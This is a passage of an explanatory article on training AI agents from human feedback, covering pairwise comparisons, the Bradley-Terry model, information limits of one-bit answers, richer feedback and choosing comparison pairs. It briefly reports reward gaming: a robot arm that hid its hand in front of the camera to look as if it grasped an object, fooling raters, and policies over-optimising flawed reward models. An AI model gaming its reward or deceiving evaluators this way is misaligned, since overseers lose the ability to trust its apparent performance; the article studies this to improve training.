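# Richer feedback than pairwise comparisons: drawings, corrections and language in the training of AI agents

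## What is a pairwise comparison, and how does it train an agent?

A pairwise comparison is a person's choice of the better of two behaviours. The person watches two short recordings of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks one. A program gathers many of these picks, fits a scoring rule to them, and trains the system to score well. Developers use this method to teach goals that nobody has managed to write as a formula. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

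An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, step after step. Its policy is the part that chooses the next action or, in a chatbot, the next word. A trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did, and a clip is a short section of a trajectory. A reward is a number assigned to a step, and reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that gets a high total reward.

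A programmer usually writes the rule that gives an agent its reward. That works for a game with a score, but it works badly for chores such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which are examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). If the rule is a simple formula over a robot's sensor readings, the robot tends to satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg properly.

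Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. In clip A the arm moves slowly, holds the cup steady and keeps well away from the laptop. In clip B it moves faster, wobbles and passes closer to the laptop. A person who watches both clips prefers A. Roboticists have studied similar tasks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a real arm learned features such as the cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated an arm with a coffee cup near a laptop and a person, with other objects as distractions. They described each trajectory by its distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person and how upright the cup was. The reward is a weighted sum of these measurements, and the robot has to find the weights that match what the person cares about.

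### The loop

The 2017 system repeated five steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The program cuts two clips from them, each one to two seconds long, and shows them side by side.
3. The person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program throws away any pair that drew a "can't tell".
4. The program fits a reward model to all the answers so far. This is a neural network that takes in what the agent observed and did at one step and returns a number.
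5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of that predicted reward as it can. The policy's behaviour changes, which supplies new clips for step 2.

The agent never waits for the person, because it keeps acting while the system asks for comparisons and fits the reward model to the answers. A deep reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to grade. The reward model makes training practical because, once it has learned to imitate the person's judgement, it grades everything the agent does, and the person looks at less than one per cent of it.

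### From choices to scores

Step 4 has to turn choices into numbers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that meet in pairs; chess ratings rest on essentially the same one. Add up the reward model's numbers over each clip and write the totals as $R_A$ and $R_B$. The model then gives the probability that the person picks A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

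Suppose a half-trained reward model gives clip A of the coffee robot a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the person picks A, the penalty for that prediction is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person picks B, it is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to shrink the sum of these penalties over all recorded answers. Here the person picks A, so training widens the gap between A and B, with a push proportional to 0.27, the difference between the predicted chance and 1. When the network already gives the person's choice a probability close to 1, training on that pair barely changes it.

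The prediction depends only on the gap between the two totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Comparisons therefore can't fix the absolute level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores before using them to train the policy. They also adjusted the formula, which implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better. In practice, people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that any given answer was random. This lowers our 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Without this allowance, a single wrong answer on a pair with a gap of 10 would add a penalty of 10, enough to skew the whole fit towards that mistake. The allowance reduces the penalty to about 3.

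The person's choice of A leaves open which of its differences from B mattered: the speed, the steadiness or the distance from the laptop.

### The 2017 experiment

Learning from comparisons was already several years old when researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind jointly tried it on large neural networks. They took tasks that came with a built-in score and hid the score from the agent. Eight tasks involved simulated robots that had to run, swim, balance or reach, and seven were Atari video games. Contractors read a sentence or two about the task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per answer and between half an hour and five hours in total.

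With about 700 comparisons per robot task, the agents did almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. The researchers also tested the system with a program that answered according to that score in place of a person. Depending on the robot task, human answers were anywhere from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. The games were harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons each, agents learned substantially on most of them. They never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human answers did better than a standard algorithm trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car and the game's score did not. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

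In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in sequence, landing upright each time, although the task had no built-in score. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 bits of feedback, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A person spent less than an hour giving this feedback, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. An OpenAI researcher also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip.

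The researchers supplied the 900 bits of backflip feedback themselves and knew exactly what they wanted. The contractors had written guidance, which the longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reprints. For the four-legged "Ant" robot, they were to judge first whether it stood upright, then how fast it moved to the right. Training on their answers clearly worked better on that task than training on the simulated annotator's, apparently because of the advice about standing upright. The contractors had therefore already been given the goal in words, and they passed it on to the agent one choice at a time. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the same work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) suggested that people might one day give the feedback directly in natural language.

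The researchers asked people to choose between clips mainly because people were much more consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring each one. But part of the advantage of comparisons had nothing to do with human inconsistency. In one test, the researchers skipped human judgement and trained the reward model on the exact true score of each clip. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that the network struggled to fit them. On Atari, where the researchers had limited the scores to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. A better treatment of scale might therefore have removed some of the advantage of comparisons.

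Demonstrations had a different drawback, which is that the person has to be able to do the task, and few people can show a one-legged robot how to somersault, for example. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a learner that infers its goal from demonstrations struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

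### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

The reward model is an estimate of what the person wants, and the policy learns to score well on it. Training can keep raising these scores after the true quality has started to fall, which is called over-optimisation.

The 2017 team ran into this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback ends and reaches situations on which no person has commented. The reward model has to extrapolate there, and the policy moves toward situations where the extrapolated reward is too high. The coffee robot could fail in the same way. If every early clip showed the arm on the left half of the desk, the model's scores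 for the right half would be guesses, and training would favor whatever behavior got the highest guess.

OpenAI described a similar-looking failure with a different cause. A robot that should have grasped an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. In this case the person's answers were wrong, so more questions of the same kind would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

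Measuring over-optimisation takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between chatbot answers, optimised against the smaller models, and watched the gold score. It rose and then fell. They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When the system simply draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score follows

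$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond that point every further step does harm. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule for how much an agent can gain from more comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting policy. If the divergence limit is loose, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The rule was checked on up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people.

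The upper limit depends on how many different responses the comparisons cover, and exact scores for those same responses would run into the same limit. The proof therefore does not show that choices provide too little information. The mathematical model also treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so nothing learned about one carries over to the next. If a person tells the coffee robot to stay away from electronics, that instruction also applies to desks the robot has never seen, but the model cannot represent this.

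Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps, as the Pong failure would suggest. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and retraining a small language model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives they tried. For most methods the gains tapered off after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The comparisons were judged by another reward model instead of people, and it applied the same standard in every round, which human raters may not do.

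### What else a person could do

Comparisons remain in wide use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that preference training is one of three stages that follow the initial training on text in today's language models. The other two are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Preference training deals mostly with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where a checking program is least useful and human feedback matters most.

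Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call the pairwise comparison "a very limited way to provide feedback". They surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions, among them what the person intends, whether the feedback concerns a whole behaviour or one feature of it, and how many possible answers there are. A comparison comes out as an evaluation of two whole behaviours that the person has observed, with two possible answers. Change any of those settings and a different kind of feedback results. Sorted more simply, by what the person does, the main options look like this:

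| The person... | With the coffee robot |
|---|---|
| judges | picks clip A, or gives clip B two stars out of five |
| marks | circles the laptop in clip B, or draws a curve under the clip that dips as the cup nears it |
| explains | writes "B goes too close to the laptop" |
| corrects | pushes the arm onto a wider path, or tells it to move 20 centimetres further out |
| states a goal | before the arm moves, draws the path it should take or writes "bring the coffee and keep it clear of electronics" |

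Metz and colleagues classify full demonstrations as a separate type of feedback. A correction resembles a demonstration of only the part that went wrong, so it takes the person less effort.

Before a reward model can learn from any feedback, software has to translate it into a target, meaning the piece of behaviour being judged, and a value for that target. This is trivial for a comparison, because the program chose the two clips and the person's button press gives the verdict. It is harder for a comment like "too close to the laptop", because the software has to find the laptop in the image, work out that "close" refers to the cup's distance from it, and decide how close is too close.

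## How much can one comparison tell the learner?

A person who picks clip A over clip B sends the learner one of two possible messages, however much they noticed about the clips. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that comparisons "convey relatively little information per label". Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can be used to calculate how much.

### The one-bit ceiling

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

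$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The surprise of answer $i$ is $-\log_2 p_i$, which is zero for an answer that was certain and large for one that seemed unlikely. Entropy is the average surprise. With two possible answers, entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has probability 1/2, and it falls towards 0 as one of them becomes certain.

The half-trained reward model in the previous section estimated a 0.73 probability that the person picks A. If that is right, a pick of A carries 0.45 bits and a pick of B carries 1.89 bits. A surprising answer can therefore carry more than one bit, but surprising answers are rare, so the average here is only 0.84 bits. No probability raises the average above 1 bit.

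So far this is uncertainty about the answer, and the learner needs to know about the person's goal. Write $G$ for the goal and $F$ for the feedback. The information gain is

$$I(G;F) = H(G) - H(G \mid F) = H(F) - H(F \mid G)$$

where $H(G \mid F)$ is the uncertainty about the goal that remains, on average, after the feedback arrives. The expression on the right always has the same value, and it explains the ceiling. $H(F \mid G)$ is the uncertainty about the answer for somebody who already knows the goal. It can't be negative, so an answer can't say more about the goal than its own entropy, which for two options is at most one bit.

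Extra options raise the most information an answer can carry. A third button for "about equal" raises it to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and a five-star rating to 2.32. Ranking four clips implies six pairwise comparisons, but some of these follow from the others, so the 24 possible orders carry at most 4.58 bits. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes simulations with 100 reward functions, in which using the "about equal" answers instead of discarding them improved learning in three of four tasks.

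A question that allows a more informative answer may not yield more information, because people may find it harder to answer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that rankings take more mental effort. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) notes that a choice contains less information than a rating, but that some studies have found choices easier to give and more accurate.

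### One goal among 1,024

Suppose the coffee robot's owner has one of 1,024 possible goals, all equally likely. The learner starts with $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of uncertainty. At best, an error-free answer rules out half of the remaining goals, leaving 512, then 256, and finally one after ten answers. Nine answers can't be enough, because nine two-way answers can form only 512 different sequences, so some goals would share a sequence.

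Now let the person give the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Even somebody who knew the goal would be unsure of the answer, with an entropy of 0.722 bits. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.278 bits per answer, so ten bits take about 36 answers. The same sum for other levels of reliability gives:

| Right answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.714 | about 14 |
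| 80% | 0.278 | about 36 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 344 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The 95 per cent row matches the 2017 system's allowance for random answers.

After 20 answers at 80 per cent reliability, the learner has at most 5.6 of the ten bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then implies that any method of guessing the goal will be wrong at least 34 per cent of the time. These figures are best cases, because they assume that every question splits the remaining goals into equal halves, and few real pairs of clips do that.

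Even at one bit per answer, comparisons can in principle tell the learner a lot. The 900 answers behind OpenAI's backflip could distinguish $2^{900}$ goals, a number with 271 digits and far more than anyone needs. Comparisons are inefficient in practice because some answers repeat earlier ones, some are wrong, and some pairs of clips differ in nothing important.

### When the answer is a coin flip

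In the last row of the table, people split evenly between two clips, so nobody can predict an answer and each one has the full one bit of entropy. A program that looks for unpredictable answers would favour such a pair, even though the answers may contain no information about the goal.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for an even split. The two options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see, as when the other is a fluent chatbot answer with a subtle mistake. In the coffee example, the camera angle might hide the gap between the cup and the laptop. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

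Xing's model writes the log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the chance of one option divided by the chance of the other, as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the person gives that difference, and $\eta$ is any habit unrelated to it, such as a preference for longer answers. If $\beta$ and $\eta$ are both zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option, so the choice has one bit of entropy but carries no information about the reward.

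When attention is low, the information in an answer shrinks with the square of $\beta$. If the true rewards of two clips differ by 1 and the learner must identify the better one with at most a 10 per cent chance of error, Xing's bound requires at least three answers when $\beta = 1$ and at least 257 when $\beta = 0.1$. The learner can't work out $\beta$ by collecting more answers of the same kind, because a large difference with little attention produces the same votes as a small difference with plenty. Anything that helps people notice the difference, such as the lines OpenAI added to its grasping videos to show depth, addresses the problem more directly than extra votes do.

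Even a careful, correct answer judges only whole clips, while the reward model has to assign a number to every step. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain the order of clips without fixing the reward at each step. A model can fit the choice of clip A by rewarding the moment when the arm swings wide of the laptop, but also by rewarding the slow start or a patch of sunlight that happened to fall on the desk. Kaufmann and colleagues, citing work by Tien and others, link this error of rewarding noise to the small amount of information in each label.

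### Length, information and use

A written comment can give the learner more information about the goal than a button press, but the gain is much smaller than the difference in length. The comment "B goes too close to the laptop" has 30 characters, which a computer typically stores in 240 bits. Suppose the person cares about exactly one of four measurements: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person, or how upright the cup is. If the learner starts by treating all four as equally likely, the comment identifies the right one and supplies $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits about the goal. If clip A does better on two of the measurements and clip B on the other two, a correct button press supplies 1 bit, half as much as the comment.

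A comment's advantage over a button press grows with the number of possible concerns, since naming one of 64 features would give the learner 6 bits. But some comments have little or no advantage. "Thanks, I watched both clips twice, and on balance I think I liked the first one a little better" takes up 768 bits of storage and tells the learner hardly more than a button press would. A second complaint about the laptop adds nothing if the learner has already drawn the full conclusion from the first.

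And the two bits are worth something only if the learner can extract them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. By the standard definition, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decode it. For a reader who can't break the code, it is useless. They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply:

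$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(F \to G) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(G) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(G \mid F)$$

Each term is the lowest average penalty that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when predicting the goal, one without the feedback and the other with it. The penalty is the logarithmic one used to train reward models. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the formula equals ordinary information gain.

By the data processing inequality, processing a message can never increase the ordinary information in it, but it can increase the usable information, as decryption does. Software that finds the laptop in the picture and measures the cup's distance from it also increases the usable information in the comment. Without such software, a coffee robot gets none of the comment's two bits and would learn more from the button.

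Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much usable information different descriptions of a real person contain in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They trained a language model to predict how a person would rate new items, such as possibly toxic conversations or moral judgements. The model received either no information about the person or one of three descriptions, which were demographic details, some of the person's past ratings, or a "value profile", a short text about the person's values that another language model wrote from those same ratings. They defined usable information as the drop in prediction error compared with receiving no information.

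On the four large datasets, past ratings helped most. The best profiles kept more than 70 per cent of that benefit, and demographics usually added little, except in a survey of political opinions. The benefit also depended on which model wrote the profiles, and on one of the four datasets, profiles from two smaller models gave no significant benefit. A few sentences can therefore hold most of the useful information in a set of ratings. But because a program derived the profiles from the ratings, they can't add anything new about the person, as the person's own comment could.

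### All feedback as a choice from a set

Comparing a button press with a sentence or a push on the robot's arm requires a common scale. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides one by treating every kind of feedback as a choice. Someone who pushes the arm could have pushed harder, pushed the other way or left it alone. The learner infers what reward would make the actual push a good choice compared with these alternatives.

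The method needs two ingredients. One is the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that were open to the person, whether or not anybody listed them. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which links each option to robot behaviour, because a reward applies to trajectories and has no direct meaning for a sentence or a push. For the coffee robot they look like this:

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
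|---|---|---|
| comparison | either of the two clips | the chosen clip |
| demonstration | any trajectory the person could have shown | the trajectory shown |
| push on the arm | any push at that moment | the robot's path, smoothly bent through the new point |
| instruction | any instruction the person might have given | all trajectories that obey it |
| off switch | pressing it or leaving it | stopping here or carrying on |

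The probability that a person with reward $r$ chooses option $c^*$ is then

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}$$

If an option stands for many trajectories, as an instruction does, $r(\psi(c))$ is their average reward. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and at very large $\beta$ the person always chooses the best. With two clips and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. To learn from a choice, the program multiplies its current probability for each candidate reward by the formula's value under that reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

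The learner can draw better conclusions by considering the options that the person passed over. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and the formula takes that into account. Nobody sees the full set of options, however, so the program's designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess can mislead the program. For example, the program may assume that the person could have pushed the robot's arm from any side. If the person could reach only one side, the program will wrongly infer that they preferred it. People also depart from the formula in more systematic ways, which a later section covers.

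The common scale is information gain. Let $b(r)$ be the probability that the learner currently gives to reward $r$. The expected gain from a type of feedback is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\, b(r')}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability of the choice under the true reward divided by its average probability over all candidate rewards. If the learner considers two rewards equally likely and the person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, a correct answer contributes $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ and a wrong one $\log_2(0.2/0.5) = -1.32$. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.278 bits, as in the table above. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should compute this number for each type of feedback and ask for the type with the highest value, adjusted if necessary for the time it takes the person. The same number can rank pairs of clips, and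 in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) the learner learned faster from pairs chosen this way than from pairs chosen by an older rule.

### Demonstrations against comparisons

A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, so it can convey far more than one bit. Jeon and colleagues tested how much of this advantage a learner gets. Their simulated agent crossed grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, and its reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in the squares on its path. The learner had ten questions to find the weights. It could ask for demonstrations, for comparisons, or for whichever of the two was expected to leave the smaller set of possible weights. The researchers repeated this for 50 different true rewards and tested the results on grids the learner had not used for questions.

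Demonstrations narrowed the set of weights quickly and then stalled. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed it further. When the program could ask for either, it did better than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than with comparisons alone to reach its result. It did best by starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons. A likely reason is that many different weights lead to the same best path. Once all the remaining weights lead to the same best path, another demonstration adds no information, but a comparison between two inferior paths may still distinguish them.

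A case study in the same paper shows that a robot may not need to identify the exact reward to behave correctly. A simulated arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, with 1,371 candidate weightings. Singling out one would take at least eleven perfect comparisons. The researchers instead gave a hand-written reward that worked in two situations, one improved trajectory and one comparison. Several weightings remained, but all of them produced the right behaviour in the four situations tested. The researchers chose each piece of feedback for the demonstration, so the case shows what is possible but is weak evidence of what a typical user would manage.

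In the grid experiment the simulated person never made a mistake. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They used smaller grids with four colours and calculated the information gain from the best available demonstration and the best available comparison at different values of $\beta$. Demonstrations still gave more information when the person was reliable (high $\beta$), but comparisons gave more when the person was unreliable (low $\beta$). $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of feedback, so the result does not depend on comparisons being easier to answer.

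Their explanation concerns the options that give the learner no information. A simplified example with the coffee robot illustrates it. The person again cares about one of four things, and each has one distinctive path that serves it well. The path for the person's actual concern has a reward of 1. The other three distinctive paths have a reward of 0, as do twenty ordinary paths that serve none of the four concerns in particular. A demonstration is a choice among all 24 paths. In a comparison, the robot shows two of the distinctive paths.

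| | Reliable person ($\beta = 5$) | Unreliable person ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the fitting path | 87% of the time | 11% of the time |
| Information from a demonstration | 1.6 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Information from a comparison | 0.47 bits | 0.08 bits |

When free to choose any path, the unreliable person usually picks one of the twenty ordinary ones, which teaches the robot nothing. A comparison excludes those paths, so the person's weak preference is more likely to show. But the robot has to guess which two paths to show, and half the time neither reflects the person's real concern, so the answer is random. This makes the comparison less useful for a reliable person, whose free choice would nearly always have revealed the concern. With many more possible concerns, the robot would guess wrong more often, and demonstrations could become the better option again.

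This makes "demonstrations first, comparisons later" a poor general rule. The best order depends on how well the person can demonstrate, and a task like steering a one-legged robot would put most people in the right-hand column. But the evidence for the crossover is a calculation. Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who found comparisons easy and demonstrations hard because the researchers had made the controls slippery. The study tested whether estimating each person's $\beta$ improves learning, which it did for demonstrations, but it did not test the crossover.

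### Many people, many small preferences

Some people who train language models, however, emphasize how much information human preferences contain. Asked why preference training works so well, Amanda Askell, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, answers in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that "there's just a huge amount of information in the data that humans provide". People notice different small details. One person may care whether an answer uses semicolons correctly, and someone else looking at that person's choice would have no idea why they made it. A model trained on a great many such choices can pick up the pattern.

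This is compatible with the one-bit ceiling, which applies to each answer, so a hundred thousand answers can carry up to a hundred thousand bits. But in a pooled dataset, each answer may carry very little information about a particular preference. In the semicolon example, suppose that one rater in fifty always chooses the answer with better semicolons, and that semicolons make no difference to the others. The better semicolons then win 51 per cent of the time. Each choice carries about 0.0003 bits about semicolons, so the learner needs roughly 3,500 choices for a single bit. That is feasible for a company with millions of comparisons but not for the owner of one coffee robot. A single written comment, "wrong semicolon", would convey the same preference.

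Mixing everyone's answers together causes part of the loss. If the records show who made each choice, the semicolon enthusiast's answers are soon easy to spot. Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that a person's past ratings help predict the next one.

Askell also thinks that much of preference training draws out abilities the model acquired in its initial training on text. That reduces the number of bits required. If the initial training has already cut the 1,024 possible goals to 16, four perfect answers are enough to find the right one. A language model has probably learned good punctuation from text and needs only a little feedback to learn that people want it. A reward model trained from scratch, like those of 2017, also has to learn to interpret its input from the same answers.

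Pooling can also rank options wrongly, even with more data. Xing gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The flaw in C is obvious next to B, and the other differences are hard to see. In one version, 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B first, because B's large win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins.

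No single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages from such votes. Xing looked for this kind of mismatch in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The part of the voting pattern that no set of scores could fit was 4.2 per cent, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone. Uneven attention is one possible cause, but combining votes from people with different tastes, or on questions about different subjects, can produce the same mismatch. The effect was also small in this case, as the best set of scores lost about 0.003 bits per vote.

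## Can better-chosen comparisons make up for thin answers?

A developer can keep the two buttons and choose better pairs of clips to compare. The ten-answer best case in the previous section needs pairs that split the remaining goals in half, which random pairs rarely do. A program that chooses its pairs well might therefore need far fewer answers. People would have nothing new to learn, and the software wouldn't have to interpret drawings or sentences.

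### Asking where the predictions disagree

Earlier methods of choosing pairs for language models cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a nine-billion-parameter language model that did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as a conventionally trained copy did with 200,000.

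The conventional method, called offline training, collects every choice on responses from the starting model, then fits the reward model, then trains the policy. The new method repeats a short loop for every 64 prompts:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks on top of the reward model each predict, for every pair, how likely the annotator is to prefer the first response.
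3. The program picks the pair on which the hundred predictions vary most, and the annotator chooses between the two responses.
4. The program uses the 64 answers to update the reward model and the hundred networks.
5. It then uses the new reward model to update the policy, which writes the responses for the next batch.

Step 3 avoids the coin-flip problem. Suppose all hundred networks give the first response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The answer is unpredictable, but it can't show that one network is more accurate than another, so the program skips the pair. On another pair, half of the networks give the first response a 90 per cent chance and the other half give it 10 per cent. The average is again 50 per cent, but the answer will be evidence for one half over the other. If one half is right, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about which one.

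For the coffee robot, half of the networks might have attributed the owner's earlier choices to speed and the other half to distance from the laptop. The program would then pair a clip of the robot moving slowly near the laptop with one of it moving fast far from the laptop. The published examples are similar. One prompt asked whether a remark about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

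When the policy is updated after every batch, performance is known to rise for a while and then collapse. The training signal for a response is the predicted chance that it beats the other response in the pair, minus one half. A response with a 0.73 chance gets 0.23, and the other gets −0.23. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to every signal, and performance no longer collapsed.

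The tenfold saving comes from several changes combined. When the researchers ran the loop with two of the 16 responses picked at random, it still did much better than offline training. So part of the gain comes from asking about the policy's current responses, and only the rest from choosing the pairs deliberately.

The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with a million choices doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each method's results with the curve

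$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the share of wins against the starting model after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. They then extended the curve for offline training to a billion choices, about 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. Under this formula the projected saving depends on the ratio of the two methods' exponents $b$, so a small error in either one changes the result at a million choices a great deal.

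A simulated annotator answered all the questions. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. It used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its scores into probabilities, then sampled its answers from those probabilities. Its mistakes therefore followed exactly the pattern the learner assumed, whereas people also make mistakes when a difference is large but hard to see. The same annotator determined the final win rates, so the test could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the annotator's errors.

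### When random pairs do just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs rather than drawing them at random. The researchers trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy from the choices without a separate reward model. Their program selected the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The resulting models won no more often than models trained on random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

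Selecting pairs did protect the weakest model, Gemma-2B. When it trained on random pairs for harmlessness, some runs collapsed, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by roughly ten points. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed. Oh and colleagues suspect that a well-pretrained model's responses already vary enough for a random pair to be useful.

The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Oh and colleagues had no set of reward models to check for disagreement. The DeepMind team also tried online training without a reward model but could not make it competitive.

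A third experiment shows that the best pairs depend on what the developer wants to train. For Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 language models wrote responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge labelled them. The researchers used the labelled pairs to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model directly and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the gain over the starting model on benchmarks for each:

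| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| greatest uncertainty about the answer | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| one large and one small model of the same family, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With pairs chosen for a large gap in quality, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 labels on random pairs. But the rule in the last row, which uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better, produced the best fine-tuned model and the worst reward model. A policy can evidently improve a lot by training on a good response paired with a bad one, even if nobody has judged either. Needing fewer labels helps developers, but it is poor evidence that each label carried more information about what people want. When one response is obviously better,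 the label is nearly certain in advance, so it carries very little information.

### Ranking several outputs at once

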